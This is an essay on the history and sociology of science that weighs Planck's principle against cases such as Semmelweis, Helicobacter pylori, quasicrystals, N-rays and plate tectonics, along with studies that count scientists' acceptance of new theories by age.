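Most of Europe first heard about Semmelweis's 1847 figures, which were weak evidence compared with the seemingly decisive ones from 1848. His friend Ferdinand von Hebra announced them in a Vienna medical journal at the end of 1847 and invited other maternity clinics to test the method. In Semmelweis's monthly table, 27 of 928 mothers died from January to March 1847, before anyone washed in chlorine. That rate of 2.9 per cent was slightly lower than the rate over the seven months with washing. The apparent improvement came entirely from the high death rate in April and May, when 93 of 606 died. In 1841 alone, monthly rates had ranged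 from under 1 per cent to over 22 per cent. Johann Klein, the head of the clinic, attributed the fall in deaths to natural variation, which was a reasonable interpretation of these numbers.

Deaths had also risen again that autumn, after the clinic admitted a woman with an infected cancer of the womb. The staff examined her and then went straight on to other patients, many of whom died. Semmelweis realised that living patients could also be a source of infection, and ordered washing between examinations. But his friends left this out when they publicised his theory, as *Ignaz Semmelweis* recounts, so a critic who had seen childbed fever with no corpse nearby could think the theory refuted. Carl Levy, a professor in Copenhagen, objected that so little matter from under a fingernail could not kill anyone. This would be a sensible objection if the matter were a poison, but it contained bacteria,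 which multiply, and nobody could yet have told him that.

Semmelweis did little to help his own case. In 1849 he put matter from infected patients into nine rabbits that had just given birth, and seven developed similar damage, but he did not publish the result at the time. He wrote later that he had trusted time to "break a path for the truth". His full account, with the complete 1848 figures, appeared in 1861, fourteen years after the washing began, in a long book, much of which attacked his critics. Its table also mistakenly gives 912 births for February 1847, where the percentage beside it fits only 312, so anyone who adds up the column gets a death rate of 5.6 per cent before washing instead of 7.8.

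Lynøe and colleagues blame the rejection on the premature announcement of the results and the authority of the men who dismissed them. They think doctors would have accepted the results if Semmelweis had presented hand washing as a procedure that worked, without a theory. The monthly figures make the premature announcement a better explanation than authority for the first reactions, though not for what came after. When Josef Skoda, a leading Vienna physician, persuaded the medical faculty to appoint a commission on the evidence, Klein protested at being left off it, and the ministry stopped its work. This gatekeeping blocked an inquiry that could have settled the matter. Klein then declined to extend Semmelweis's appointment.

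Elsewhere the reception of Semmelweis's work was more mixed than the legend suggests. An American journal notice of January 1852, *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, called his evidence "overwhelming testimony" that doctors carried the disease between patients. Many clinics adopted chlorine washing while rejecting his explanation. British doctors had long thought the fever contagious, so they saw less that was new. In Vienna, though, the First Clinic's death rate rose back to 9.1 per cent in 1854 under a successor who kept the washing rule, at least officially. Semmelweis suspected that the staff were ignoring it, but a sceptic could just as easily have concluded that washing didn't work.

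Age explains very little here. Skoda and the pathologist Carl von Rokitansky, who supported Semmelweis, were more than ten years older than he was. His successor Carl Braun, who opposed him, was four years younger, and Friedrich Scanzoni, another prominent opponent, was about three years younger. Most doctors accepted Semmelweis's view only in the 1870s and 1880s, after the germ theory of Louis Pasteur and others had explained what doctors carried on their hands. By then many of the doctors practising in 1847 had died or retired. Replacement may therefore account for much of the change, but so may the new evidence, and no one followed individual obstetricians closely enough to separate the two.

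### Ulcers and *Helicobacter pylori*

A peptic ulcer is an open sore in the lining of the stomach or the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. Most ulcers result from infection with a spiral bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, and a short course of antibiotics cures them. For most of the twentieth century, doctors blamed acid, stress or both.

According to the usual account, a 1954 study by Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, discredited the bacterial theory for thirty years. Palmer reported that he had examined stomach biopsies from 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy, and found no bacteria. He had used a stain that shows spiral bacteria poorly. Stone Freedberg and Louis Barron had warned of this in a 1940 paper, which Palmer cited, and had recommended a silver stain. Philosophers have built on the usual account, most influentially Kevin Zollman in a model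 of how scientists share results.

Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether there was much research on the bacterial theory left for Palmer's study to end. They searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers, published between 1943 and 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those took the idea seriously at any length. They also found "acid" about thirty-five times as often as "bacter", but this is weaker evidence, since almost any paper about the stomach would mention acid. Their search missed work in other languages, and the database's coverage of the 1940s is sparse. Still, if an active group of researchers had been pursuing the bacterial theory just before Palmer's study, one would expect more than four papers to mention it.

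Researchers had rejected the theory that bacteria cause ulcers because of what looked like evidence against it. Edward Rosenow had claimed earlier in the century that streptococci caused ulcers, but other researchers could not reproduce his results. He also thought the infection started in the teeth and tonsils, so he recommended removing them. Lester Dragstedt showed that high acidity alone could produce ulcers, and that cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion often healed them. Ulcers also surged among soldiers in the Second World War, which seemed to implicate stress. Researchers kept seeing bacteria in stomachs, but they thought the bacteria were contaminants or had colonized tissue that was already damaged.

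Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, began noticing curved bacteria in inflamed stomach tissue in 1979. Barry Marshall, a young trainee, joined him, and in 1982 they took biopsies from 100 patients and managed to grow the organism. In 1984 they reported in the *Lancet* that they had found it in all 13 patients with duodenal ulcers and in 18 of the 22 with stomach ulcers. The correlation was striking, but it could not rule out the old explanation that the bacteria settle where the lining is already diseased.

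Marshall then swallowed a culture of the bacteria. In the popular version, told for example in *Publish or perish*, "Nobody believed them" until this experiment, which he undertook to convince the scientific community. He developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, but not an ulcer (Kate, Maroju and Ananthakrishnan, 2013, *Helicobacter pylori Infection and Upper Gastrointestinal Disorders*). The experiment answered the objection that the bacteria were harmless, but it did not show whether they caused ulcers or whether killing them would cure anyone.

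Clinical trials settled those questions. In 1988 Marshall, Warren and colleagues published a trial in patients with duodenal ulcers. Ulcers healed in 61 per cent of patients whose infection persisted and 92 per cent of those whose infection cleared. Within a year, 84 per cent of the healed ulcers in the first group had returned, compared with 21 per cent in the second. In 1993 an Austrian group led by Ernst Hentschel reported a trial in which neither doctors nor patients knew who was getting antibiotics. All 104 patients were infected and received an acid-reducing drug. Ulcers returned within a year in 8 per cent of those who also took antibiotics and 86 per cent of those who took a placebo. In February 1994 a consensus conference at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for every ulcer patient with the infection.

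People disagree about whether acceptance was slow. Marshall remembers being told that his results "simply could not be true". But *Helicobacter pylori-Induced Chronic Gastritis and Assessing Risks for Gastric Cancer* describes great scepticism that gave way "within a few years", and the American doctor Kimball Atwood argued in 2004 that the story of Marshall's ostracism was largely a myth. The answer depends largely on the starting point. The conference came ten years after the *Lancet* paper, six after the first substantial treatment trial and one after Hentschel's. Doctors also needed drug combinations that reliably killed the bacterium, which took years to find. A decade seems about right for opinion to turn against a theory that had a working treatment behind it, but practice changed more slowly. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later put the share of American ulcer patients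 receiving antibiotics in 1995 at only about 5 per cent.

However one measures the interval, ten years is too short for most of the specialists to have retired, so many of them must have changed their minds.

### Quasicrystals and Linus Pauling

The case of quasicrystals comes closest to Planck's picture of an opponent who dies unconvinced. On 8 April 1982 Dan Shechtman, an Israeli materials scientist working at the US National Bureau of Standards, passed an electron beam through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese. The beam scattered into sharp spots, which meant the atoms were ordered. But the spots formed rings of ten, a pattern that, according to the textbooks, no crystal could produce.

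Textbooks had a proof that the only rotations short of a full turn that can leave a crystal looking the same are half, third, quarter and sixth turns. They defined a crystal as a pattern that repeats at regular intervals, so its atoms sit on a lattice. If turning the lattice through an angle *θ* leaves it looking the same, the rotation carries every lattice point to a lattice point. The matrix for that rotation, using the lattice's own steps as units, therefore has only whole-number entries, and its diagonal entries add up to a whole number. For a rotation in a plane, that sum is always 2 cos *θ*, whichever units one uses, so it can only be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. These values correspond to half, third, quarter, sixth and full turns. A tenth of a turn is ruled out because 2 cos 36° is about 1.618, which is not a whole number.

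The proof is correct, but the assumption that atoms can be ordered only in repeating patterns was wrong. In the 1970s, the mathematician Roger Penrose had already found tiles that cover a plane in an orderly pattern that never repeats, but few metallurgists had reason to know about them.

Another possible explanation was twinning, in which several normal crystals grow together at angles and their combined pattern imitates a forbidden symmetry. Shechtman looked for twins and found none. His group leader was unimpressed and asked him to leave the group. The *Journal of Applied Physics* rejected a paper he wrote with Ilan Blech in 1984, but a second version, with John Cahn and Denis Gratias added as authors, appeared in *Physical Review Letters* that November. Within weeks Dov Levine and Paul Steinhardt published a theory of such structures and named them. Other laboratories soon made more of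 them.

Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel prizes and had done as much as anyone to explain how atoms bond, was 84 when he argued in *Nature* in 1985 that Shechtman had seen twinned cubic crystals with a very large repeating unit. This was a respectable position at the time, because the known quasicrystals were tiny and flawed, and crystallographers trusted X-rays, which need larger specimens, more than electron microscopes. Pauling's proposal was specific enough to test. In 1987 An-Pang Tsai and colleagues in Japan made a stable quasicrystal from aluminium, copper and iron, and such alloys soon gave X-ray patterns as sharp as those of ordinary crystals, without the signs of twinning that Pauling's model required. He adjusted the model several times but never gave it up.

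Crystallographers accepted quasicrystals before Pauling died in August 1994. In 1992 the International Union of Crystallography had redefined a crystal as a solid that gives an essentially sharp diffraction pattern. This dropped the requirement that a crystal's structure repeat, and so included the quasicrystals that Pauling said did not exist. Pauling was a very eminent holdout, and his opposition may have made life unpleasant for Shechtman, but it is hard to find anything that it delayed for long. The two and a half years between Shechtman's observation and its publication passed before Pauling had published anything on the subject.

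### Barber's sources of resistance

By the time Shechtman made his discovery, sociologists already had a standard list of reasons why scientists resist discoveries. The American sociologist Bernard Barber had set it out in a 1961 article in *Science*, "Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery". He complained that scholars had studied how churches and ideologies obstruct science but had neglected how scientists themselves obstruct it.

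Barber divided the sources of resistance into cultural and social. The cultural sources are the theories a scientist already holds, beliefs about proper method, and religious convictions. Lord Kelvin's trouble with Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism was about method, since he wanted a mechanical model and Maxwell's equations did not supply one. The social sources concern relations among scientists. A discoverer may have low standing or come from another speciality, scientific societies and journals may favour their own, rival schools may fight, and older scientists may resist younger ones. Barber illustrates the effect of standing with a paper that Lord Rayleigh, one of the most respected physicists in Britain, submitted to the British Association. His name somehow came off it, and the committee rejected it as the work of a crank, but found merit in it after learning who had written it.

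Barber's list is more useful than Planck's remark because it includes causes other than age. In the cases above, resistance seems to have come mostly from ideas. Pauling and the ulcer specialists had theories that had served them well, Levy had a sensible belief about doses, and only Klein's behaviour over the commission looks mainly social. But the list doesn't show how common each cause is, because Barber collected examples of each kind of resistance, and one can find an example of almost anything in four centuries of science. His categories also mix good reasons with bad ones. Scientists rejected quasicrystals because they conflicted with what was already known, which is also why they rightly reject perpetual motion machines.

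### The laureates' stories

Juan Miguel Campanario, a Spanish physicist, has done the most to collect cases since Barber. His *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries* (2009) brings together accounts by Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine from their autobiographies, Nobel lectures and similar writings. Nineteen described scepticism or neglect from other scientists, and 24 described trouble with editors or referees over work that later won the prize.

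Some of these accounts are strong evidence of poor judgement. Frits Zernike, who invented the phase-contrast microscope, demonstrated it to the Zeiss company in 1932, and one of its oldest scientists told him that if it had any practical value, the company would have invented it itself. Isidor Rabi and Polykarp Kusch, both Nobel laureates, went to Charles Townes's office and told him to stop wasting money on the work that led to the laser. In 1980 the US National Institutes of Health rejected Mario Capecchi's proposal to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He did the work anyway, and when he applied again four years later, the same panel wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice."

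Many of the other cases do not show the kind of resistance that concerned Planck. *Nature* declined Hans Krebs's paper on the citric acid cycle in 1937 because it already had enough letters for seven or eight weeks. It offered to hold the paper, but Krebs published it elsewhere within two months. The first journal Arne Tiselius tried considered his work too "physical" for biochemists, and when another published it, he received many requests for copies. *Physical Review* made Murray Gell-Mann change the name of his particles. Frank Macfarlane Burnet's paper was returned because it needed more experiments, which he then did. In at least four of the nineteen cases counted as sceptical receptions, the work was ignored rather than criticised. Allan Cormack published the mathematics behind the CT scanner in 1963 and 1964 and received little response, though a Swiss centre for avalanche research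 did request a reprint.

Campanario acknowledges that his collection cannot show how often prizewinners met resistance. By 2008 more than 500 people had won these prizes, so his 43 are about 8 per cent of them, but the other 92 per cent include people who met no resistance, people who met it and never wrote about it, and people whose memoirs he did not find. Joshua Lederberg, who won the prize at 33 for work on the genetics of bacteria, is not among the 43 because the list covers only rejections. In *resistance to scientific discovery*, a reply to a letter from Campanario, Lederberg (2004) reported "reasonable skepticism, but nothing daunting". He thought it helped that other laboratories could easily repeat his experiments.

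A survey improves on a search of memoirs only if enough scientists reply. Campanario and Acedo (2007), in *Rejecting highly cited papers*, wrote to 815 authors of highly cited articles and received 132 replies. Of those who replied, 85, or 64 per cent, reported difficulty with referees, editors or other scientists. The share among all 815 could be anywhere from 10 per cent, if none of the others had difficulty, to 94 per cent, if all of them did. Scientists with a grievance also had more reason to reply. In addition, the survey counts an ordinary rejection letter as a difficulty, and most scientists receive many of these whether or not their work is good.

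*Scientific Productivity and Idea Acceptance in Nobel Laureates* avoids self-report. It uses citations and journal prestige to compare the first, most cited and last papers that each of 204 laureates from 1980 to 2009 published on their prizewinning idea. The last papers generally did worst. This may reflect the measure more than resistance, because later papers on a familiar idea attract fewer citations than the paper people learned it from. The sample also included only laureates, so it cannot show how ideas that never won a prize were received.

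### The rejected ideas that were wrong

The main problem with all of this evidence, including the case histories, is that it covers only ideas that eventually succeeded. Scientific American's *Why Are Scientists So Fascinated by Rejection?* remarks that these incidents are famous because scientists love rejection stories. Those stories are about rejected papers that turned out to be right, and they leave out the papers that deserved rejection.

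Invented numbers can illustrate how much the missing cases matter. Suppose scientists put forward 1,000 surprising claims, of which 100 are true.

| | Experts resist | Experts accept quickly |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 30 | 70 |
| False claims | 810 | 90 |

Experts here resist 30 per cent of true claims and 90 per cent of false ones. If an expert resists a claim, the chance that it is true is 30 in 840, or under 4 per cent. But historians and memoirists draw nearly all their cases from the 30 true claims that experts resisted, in the top left corner. Someone who read only those cases would think that experts always resist the truth and that meeting resistance is a sign of being right. Neither conclusion follows, and the same 30 cases would exist even if experts had readily accepted 7,000 other true claims.

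N-rays were one of the false claims. In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at Nancy in France, announced a new kind of radiation that slightly brightened a faint spark or a glowing screen. Observers judged the brightness by eye in a dark room. Dozens of scientists, most of them French, confirmed the effect, and many others saw nothing. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory, where an aluminium prism supposedly spread the rays into a spectrum. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark, and the experimenters went on reporting the same spectrum. Most physicists outside France dropped the subject after he published this, and French interest faded soon afterwards. Blondlot seems never to have accepted that he was wrong. If N-rays had been real, Barber's article would include his critics as examples of scientists who resisted a discovery.

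Polywater lasted longer. In the 1960s the Soviet chemist Boris Deryagin reported a dense, syrupy form of water that condensed in very thin quartz tubes. Hundreds of papers followed before chemists traced its properties to impurities. Deryagin conceded this in 1973, at about 71, despite his eminence and the years of work he had built on the idea.

Sceptics turned out to be right about cold fusion too. In March 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, two established electrochemists, announced that passing a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode produced more heat than chemistry could explain, and that the source was nuclear fusion. Physicists pointed out that the known reaction would release about a trillion neutrons a second for each watt of heat, enough to endanger anyone standing nearby. Laboratories around the world tried the experiment within weeks, and most found no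 excess heat. Its remaining supporters often compare themselves with Wegener and Semmelweis, but the comparison is not evidence for cold fusion, because anyone whose work has been rejected can make it.

*Challenging dominant physics paradigms* is a rare study of dissenters who have not yet been proved right or wrong. It draws on dozens of well-qualified scientists who reject established theories in physics, and describes how they rely on unconventional funding or their own money and publish in alternative journals. Their complaints sound much like the laureates'. Perhaps one or two of them will turn out to be right, and we will then remember how physicists treated them.

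### The true ideas that nobody resisted

Scientists often accept discoveries quickly, but these cases are easy to forget because they make dull stories. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895 and sent out his paper, with a photograph of the bones in his wife's hand, at the turn of the year. Lord Kelvin, who was 71, reportedly suspected a hoax until he read the paper, and then wrote to congratulate Röntgen. Within weeks, other physicists had repeated the experiment and doctors were using the rays to look at fractures. The discovery was very surprising, but anyone with common laboratory equipment could check it, and the result was a photograph, so it did not depend on what an observer could see in the dark.

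High-temperature superconductors are a closer match for cold fusion. A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance, and by 1986 the record temperature for one had been 23 degrees above absolute zero for thirteen years. That year Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller of IBM's laboratory in Zurich reported signs of superconductivity at about 30 degrees in a ceramic, a class of material that most specialists considered unpromising. A group in Tokyo confirmed the result before the end of the year. By March 1987 other groups had passed 90 degrees, and physicists at a crowded meeting in New York discussed the work until the early morning. Bednorz and Müller won the Nobel Prize that October. The Utah press conference on cold fusion came three years after their report. Physicists rushed to test both startling claims, but only the superconductivity experiment worked when others repeated it.

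These examples are biased, because both concern phenomena that can be reproduced in a laboratory. Physicists still have no agreed theory of why those ceramics superconduct. Planck's quarrel over the second law, Wegener's theory and the bacterial theory of ulcers all required people to reinterpret evidence they already had, and there may be no quick test for that. The X-ray case therefore rules out the idea that scientists generally dislike being surprised, but it does not prove that they accept new theories easily.

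The selection problem also affects claims that wrongful rejection is rare. Radomski and colleagues argue that few scientific communities have abandoned a superior theory altogether, and name Mendel's genetics, continental drift and the bacterial theory of ulcers as the most prominent cases. Usually, they say, the community splits and the controversy keeps the theory alive. That may be true, but we know about these three cases only because somebody revived the theories, and a correct theory that was never revived would not be on the list.

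### What a fair sample would look like

To estimate how often scientists resist correct theories, a researcher would have to choose the theories before knowing how they turned out. The researcher might take every manuscript that certain journals received from, for example, 1960 to 1965, and every grant application to certain agencies, and ask specialists to pick out those that contradicted the accepted view at the time. The specialists should not know what happened next, but this would be hard to ensure because they will recognise the famous claims. The researcher would then trace each claim for thirty or forty years, recording who opposed it, on what grounds and for how long. One rejection letter would not be enough to count as resistance. A stricter definition might require that most specialists who addressed the claim in print still rejected it five years after the evidence became good.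 Other specialists would judge when the evidence became good, using the papers available at the time.

The sample would have to be large. If 5 per cent of such claims are true, finding 100 true ones means following 2,000. If experts resisted 30 of those 100, the margin of error would still be about nine percentage points either way, and it would be wider within each group if the researcher divided the cases by field or by the age of the opponents. The researcher should also follow the false claims. A field can resist fewer true theories by accepting more claims of every kind, so judging whether that would be an improvement requires counting both the true claims it resists and the false ones it accepts.

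Part of this is feasible. Campanario suggests opening the archives of the journals that rejected laureates' papers, and those archives also contain everyone else's submissions. Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero did something similar for medicine in 2015, when they traced 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading journals. The editors had generally chosen well, in that the papers they rated poorly later received fewer citations. But the journals had rejected all of the 14 most cited papers. A collection of rejection stories would have included only the second finding. However, citations don't measure whether a paper is correct, and few of the manuscripts proposed a new theory.

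Even with a perfect archive, a study would record a correct theory as false if scientists still rejected it, and so would understate the resistance it set out to measure. It would also miss theories that never reach an editor. Lederberg thought peer review worked fairly well, and that its worst effect was probably the "internalized dampening of ambition", which makes scientists give up on an idea before anyone can reject it.

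## Counts of who accepted a new theory, and at what age

Counts of acceptance include the scientists who took up a theory without fuss as well as those who fought it, which partly corrects the bias in collections of rejection stories. Researchers list the scientists who were working in a field when a theory appeared, find out when each of them accepted it, if ever, and test whether the dates depend on age. These studies still mostly cover theories that succeeded, since hardly anyone counts the scientists who accepted failed ones such as polywater.

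Scholars quoted Planck for decades before anyone counted who accepted a new theory and at what age. Diamond (1980), in *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics*, listed places where historians, sociologists and philosophers had cited the principle. Most had repeated it or given it a qualified endorsement, two had been non-committal, and two, Paul Feyerabend and Israel Scheffler, had disapproved. As an economist, Diamond had reason to expect that Planck was right. Learning a new theory is an investment, and an older scientist has fewer years left to benefit from it.

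These studies report two kinds of result, which readers often confuse. A statistically significant age difference is one that chance alone would rarely produce. The share of variation explained measures how well age predicts who accepts the theory, and it can be small even when the difference between young and old is large. Suppose 65 of 100 younger scientists accept a theory and 35 of 100 older ones do. The young are nearly twice as likely to accept it, but the correlation is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, and its square, the share of variation explained, is 9 per cent. Studies repeatedly report that age explains less than 10 per cent of the variation, and this is usually taken as evidence against Planck. Such a low share shows that age is a poor guide to what any one scientist will do, but not that the old and the young behaved alike.

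### Darwin's British readers

The philosopher of biology David Hull, with Peter Tessner and Diamond, published the first well-known count in *Science* in November 1978 as "Planck's Principle". They asked whether, as Darwin had expected, British scientists who were younger when *On the Origin of Species* appeared in 1859 accepted evolution sooner than their elders. The sample is usually given as 67 scientists.

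The small minority who still rejected evolution after 1869 were on average almost ten years older than those who had accepted it by then. Among the majority, age in 1859 was unrelated to how quickly they accepted it, so Planck's principle fits only the last holdouts. Overall, age explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in acceptance.

Using scientists' ages in 1859, when *On the Origin of Species* appeared, matters because late accepters had more time to age before accepting the theory. Someone who was 30 that year and accepted it ten years later was 40 by then, so a study that compared ages at acceptance would find that late accepters were older even if age made no difference.

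In "Planck's Principle Revisited" (1995), the economists Sharon Levin, Paula Stephan and Mary Beth Walker returned to the Darwinian case. According to Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, they tracked the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869 and found that age had no influence. This may still be compatible with the ten-year age gap that Hull's group found between people who accepted evolution within the decade and people who did not. A study of how fast opinions changed during that decade could easily find no effect of age, and Hull's group also found none among the scientists who converted within it.

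The result depends more on what counts as accepting Darwin than on the exact sample. Hull's group counted scientists as accepting Darwin if they accepted that species descend from earlier species. Darwin also proposed natural selection as the cause, and many naturalists who accepted evolution doubted natural selection for the rest of their lives. Biologists did not broadly agree on its importance until the 1930s and 1940s. By Hull's definition, scientists accepted the new theory in about a decade, mostly by conversion. If acceptance must include natural selection, it took some seventy years, by which time everyone who had read the first edition of *On the Origin of Species* as an adult had died.

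Even on the easier definition, it can be hard to determine when a scientist accepted a theory. Charles Lyell, the leading British geologist, was 62 when the *Origin* appeared. His 1863 book on human antiquity discussed Darwin's theory at length but stopped short of endorsing it, which greatly disappointed Darwin. Lyell publicly accepted evolution a few years later, at about 70, in the tenth edition of his *Principles of Geology*. A coder could reasonably use either date, or decide that he had privately changed his mind before both.

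### Quantitative economic history

Diamond repeated the exercise on his own profession, looking at cliometrics, the study of economic history with formal economic theory and statistics. Cliometrics spread from the late 1950s, mainly in the United States. Using the Economic History Association's 1977 directory, he classed 117 people as cliometricians or non-cliometricians and tested whether year of birth predicted their group. Year of birth was a statistically significant predictor, but it explained less than 10 per cent of the variance.

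Diamond's classification is weaker evidence about resistance than it looks. It shows who was doing cliometrics in 1977, but not when they started or whether they had ever opposed it. An economic historian born in 1910 had probably trained among historians and never learned to run a regression, and might have admired the new work without being able to produce it. People who disliked cliometrics enough could also leave the association, which would remove them from the directory. Cliometrics is also harder to call correct in the way that plate tectonics was, because it is a method, and a historian can decline to adopt a method without denying any fact.

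The newcomers in Diamond's count later became the field's established scholars, and the field was then slow to adopt another new method. Margo (2018), in *Integration of Economic History*, found that economic historians were slower than labour economists to take up econometrics, and that the field moved much closer to the rest of economics only with people who earned their doctorates after 2000. Young economic historians now write dissertations made up of separate essays, as other economists do, and aim for articles in general economics journals, whereas dissertations in history departments are more like drafts of books. Margo attributes part of the delay to the early cliometricians, above all Robert Fogel and Douglass North, who had given the field an identity apart from mainstream economics. The change came as their influence faded.

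Diamond had also tried to test the acceptance of marginal utility, the idea that the value of a good depends on the satisfaction from one more unit of it, but he gave up on the result. His sample came from a list of economists who had accepted the theory, and the dates of acceptance were uncertain. The people on the list were between 4 and 34 years old in 1871, the year he gave for the theory's invention, so the sample could not show how older economists received it. In the same note, he reports that David Levy had found results against Planck's principle in an unpublished study of a theory of inflation.

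### Plate tectonics, before and after 1966

Two sociologists counted earth scientists' responses to moving continents, in different periods, and their results pull in opposite directions.

John Stewart's "Drifting Continents and Colliding Interests" (1986) examined the attitudes geologists expressed towards continental drift up to the 1950s, when few accepted it. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, a review of the debate, reports three correlations. Scientists who had published more before expressing an opinion tended to be more hostile to drift. Those who had trained outside the earth sciences tended to favour it, as did those who knew Southern Hemisphere rocks. The Southern Hemisphere finding agrees with what historians say about du Toit and Daly.

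Stewart read the first and third correlations as signs of investment in orthodoxy. Someone with forty papers that assume fixed continents has more to lose than someone with four. But a scientist with forty papers has usually also seen more evidence, and in the 1930s some of that evidence, such as the apparent strength of the mantle, counted against Wegener. Either a vested interest or greater knowledge of the evidence could therefore explain the correlation. Rachel Laudan, a historian and philosopher of geology, published a response in 1987, and in his reply Stewart accepted that his figures allow more than one interpretation. They are still among the few in this literature that measure a scientist's stake in the old theory more directly than age does.

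Peter Messeri (1988), in "Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories", studied the period when opinion shifted towards "mobilist" research programmes, which assume that the continents move. He read the publications of 96 North American earth scientists who were doing relevant research in the 1960s and early 1970s, and recorded the year each began working within such a programme. He measured career age and took account of research specialism and eminence, which earlier counts had not.

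The age difference reversed as the evidence grew. Scientists who adopted the moving-continents programme by 1963 were on average 19 years further into their careers than the active scientists who had not. For those who adopted it in 1964, the gap was 23 years. From 1966, when the magnetic profiles became available and opinion shifted, the gap narrowed, and then younger scientists became more likely to adopt the programme.

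Messeri had predicted this. While most of a profession thinks a theory disreputable, a scientist can lose a job or a grant for supporting it, and people with secure careers are best placed to take that risk. Once the theory is respectable, the risk disappears, and the young adopt it faster because they have less invested in the alternative. He took the idea partly from H. Gilman McCann's study of the chemical revolution, *Chemistry Transformed* (1978), which traced the spread of Lavoisier's oxygen theory through papers written between 1760 and 1795. The first French converts, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged men with close ties to Lavoisier. Younger chemists became noticeably more likely to use the theory only after 1785, when the main wave of conversion was under way.

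The Darwinian data fit the later part of this sequence. The many scientists who converted showed no age difference, but those still holding out at the end were older. If the sequence is general, it explains much of the disagreement between studies. Older scientists would be more likely to accept a theory early on and younger scientists later, so the two effects could cancel out in a single correlation for the whole period. Researchers would also find support for Planck if they studied the last holdouts, but evidence against him if they studied the earliest adopters.

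Messeri's explanation is less secure than the reversal itself. Few people adopted the new programme before 1966, so a handful of senior men could produce the whole early gap. Harry Hess and Tuzo Wilson, both in their fifties, are obvious candidates. Senior scientists were also more likely to direct the surveys and see unpublished data, which would lead them to adopt the programme early for reasons unrelated to job security. Stewart's result also fits Messeri's account poorly. Drift was at least as risky in the 1930s as in 1963, so the scientists with long records should have been its boldest supporters, but Stewart found them the most hostile. This may be partly because a short list of geology publications belongs to an outsider as often as to a beginner, and outsiders had their own reasons for liking drift.

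Rachel and Larry Laudan proposed another explanation in 1989, one that does not involve age. They argued that scientists hold theories to standards of different strictness, so some accept a theory on evidence that does not persuade others. Agreement comes when the theory passes the strictest test, which they took to be a successful novel prediction, such as that of the symmetrical magnetic stripes. Because people of every age can be strict or lenient, this would produce a long spread of acceptance dates followed by a rush, as in 1966, with no particular pattern by age. But it does not predict the reversal that Messeri found.

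In the late eighteenth century, French chemists were getting younger on average while British chemists were getting older. McCann also thought that the ageing of the British community slowed acceptance among its members of every age. If he is right, comparing old and young chemists within Britain would understate the influence of age, because the older chemists delayed acceptance by the young as well. Two countries are too few to establish this, particularly since France was Lavoisier's own country.

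### What the counts get wrong

The samples are small. If a study has fifty accepters and seventeen holdouts, and ages within each group have a standard deviation of about twelve years, the difference between the groups' average ages has a margin of error of nearly seven years either way. Such a study can detect a ten-year gap but would usually miss one of four or five years, so a finding of "no effect of age" rules out only a large effect.

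Researchers nearly always infer acceptance from publications, which lag behind opinion and sometimes conceal it. Neil Opdyke recalled that his colleague James Heirtzler at first called the *Eltanin* profile too perfect and blamed it on electric currents in the upper mantle. Heirtzler's joint paper with Pitman later that year presented the profile as evidence for sea-floor spreading. Anyone reading only the journal would have missed his earlier objection. Messeri's measure avoids some of this difficulty because it records the programme a scientist worked in, not private belief. But it either counts a geologist who accepted the theory and carried on with unrelated mapping as a non-adopter, or leaves that geologist out.

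A bigger gap is that the counts leave out scientists who published nothing on the question. Those who do publish are more committed than average, for or against. Krill observed that mistaken scientists often just drop the subject. A geologist who gave up on fixed continents in 1967 and turned to groundwater, for example, would never appear as a convert. If older scientists drop subjects more often than younger ones, the counts overstate the share of older scientists who either converted in public or kept opposing the new theory.

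A study that counts only scientists who survived the whole period can miss a difference between age groups, because it leaves out the people Planck was talking about, opponents who died unpersuaded. Suppose a field has 20 younger and 20 older scientists, all opposed to a new theory. Over ten years, 10 of the younger scientists convert and none die. Of the older ones, 6 convert, 6 hold out and 8 die still opposed. Counting only the survivors gives a conversion rate of 50 per cent for both groups, since 6 of the 12 surviving older scientists converted. Including those who died lowers the older group's rate to 30 per cent.

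Neither figure is quite a fair test of whether older scientists are slower to accept a theory, because those who died had less time to change their minds. The usual remedy is to calculate the fraction of each age group that accepts the theory each year, counting only scientists who are alive and have not already accepted it. Scientists who die are therefore included for the years they lived. This method does not answer the question about replacement, which requires counting the eight opponents who died unpersuaded.

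Age is also tied to training, date of birth and status. In a study made at one moment, a 60-year-old has lived longer than a 30-year-old but also went to university thirty years earlier. Gingras, Larivière and colleagues (2008), in *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns*, raise this problem about their own finding that Quebec professors cite older and older literature after 40. They compared different people of different ages rather than following the same people through their careers, so some of the pattern may come from the conditions in which each generation was hired. Diamond's count is fully subject to this weakness. Messeri's controls help, but dividing 96 people by specialism, eminence and career stage leaves very few in each group.

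### Birth order, new fields and newer data

In *Born to Rebel* (1996), the historian of science Frank Sulloway argued that birth order predicts openness to radical ideas better than age does, because firstborn children side with their parents and the established order while later children look for other ways to stand out. He collected biographical data on thousands of people in past controversies and had historians rate their positions. He concluded that laterborn scientists were roughly twice as likely as firstborns to support new theories. He also calculated that an 80-year-old laterborn was as receptive to Darwin's theory as a 25-year-old firstborn.

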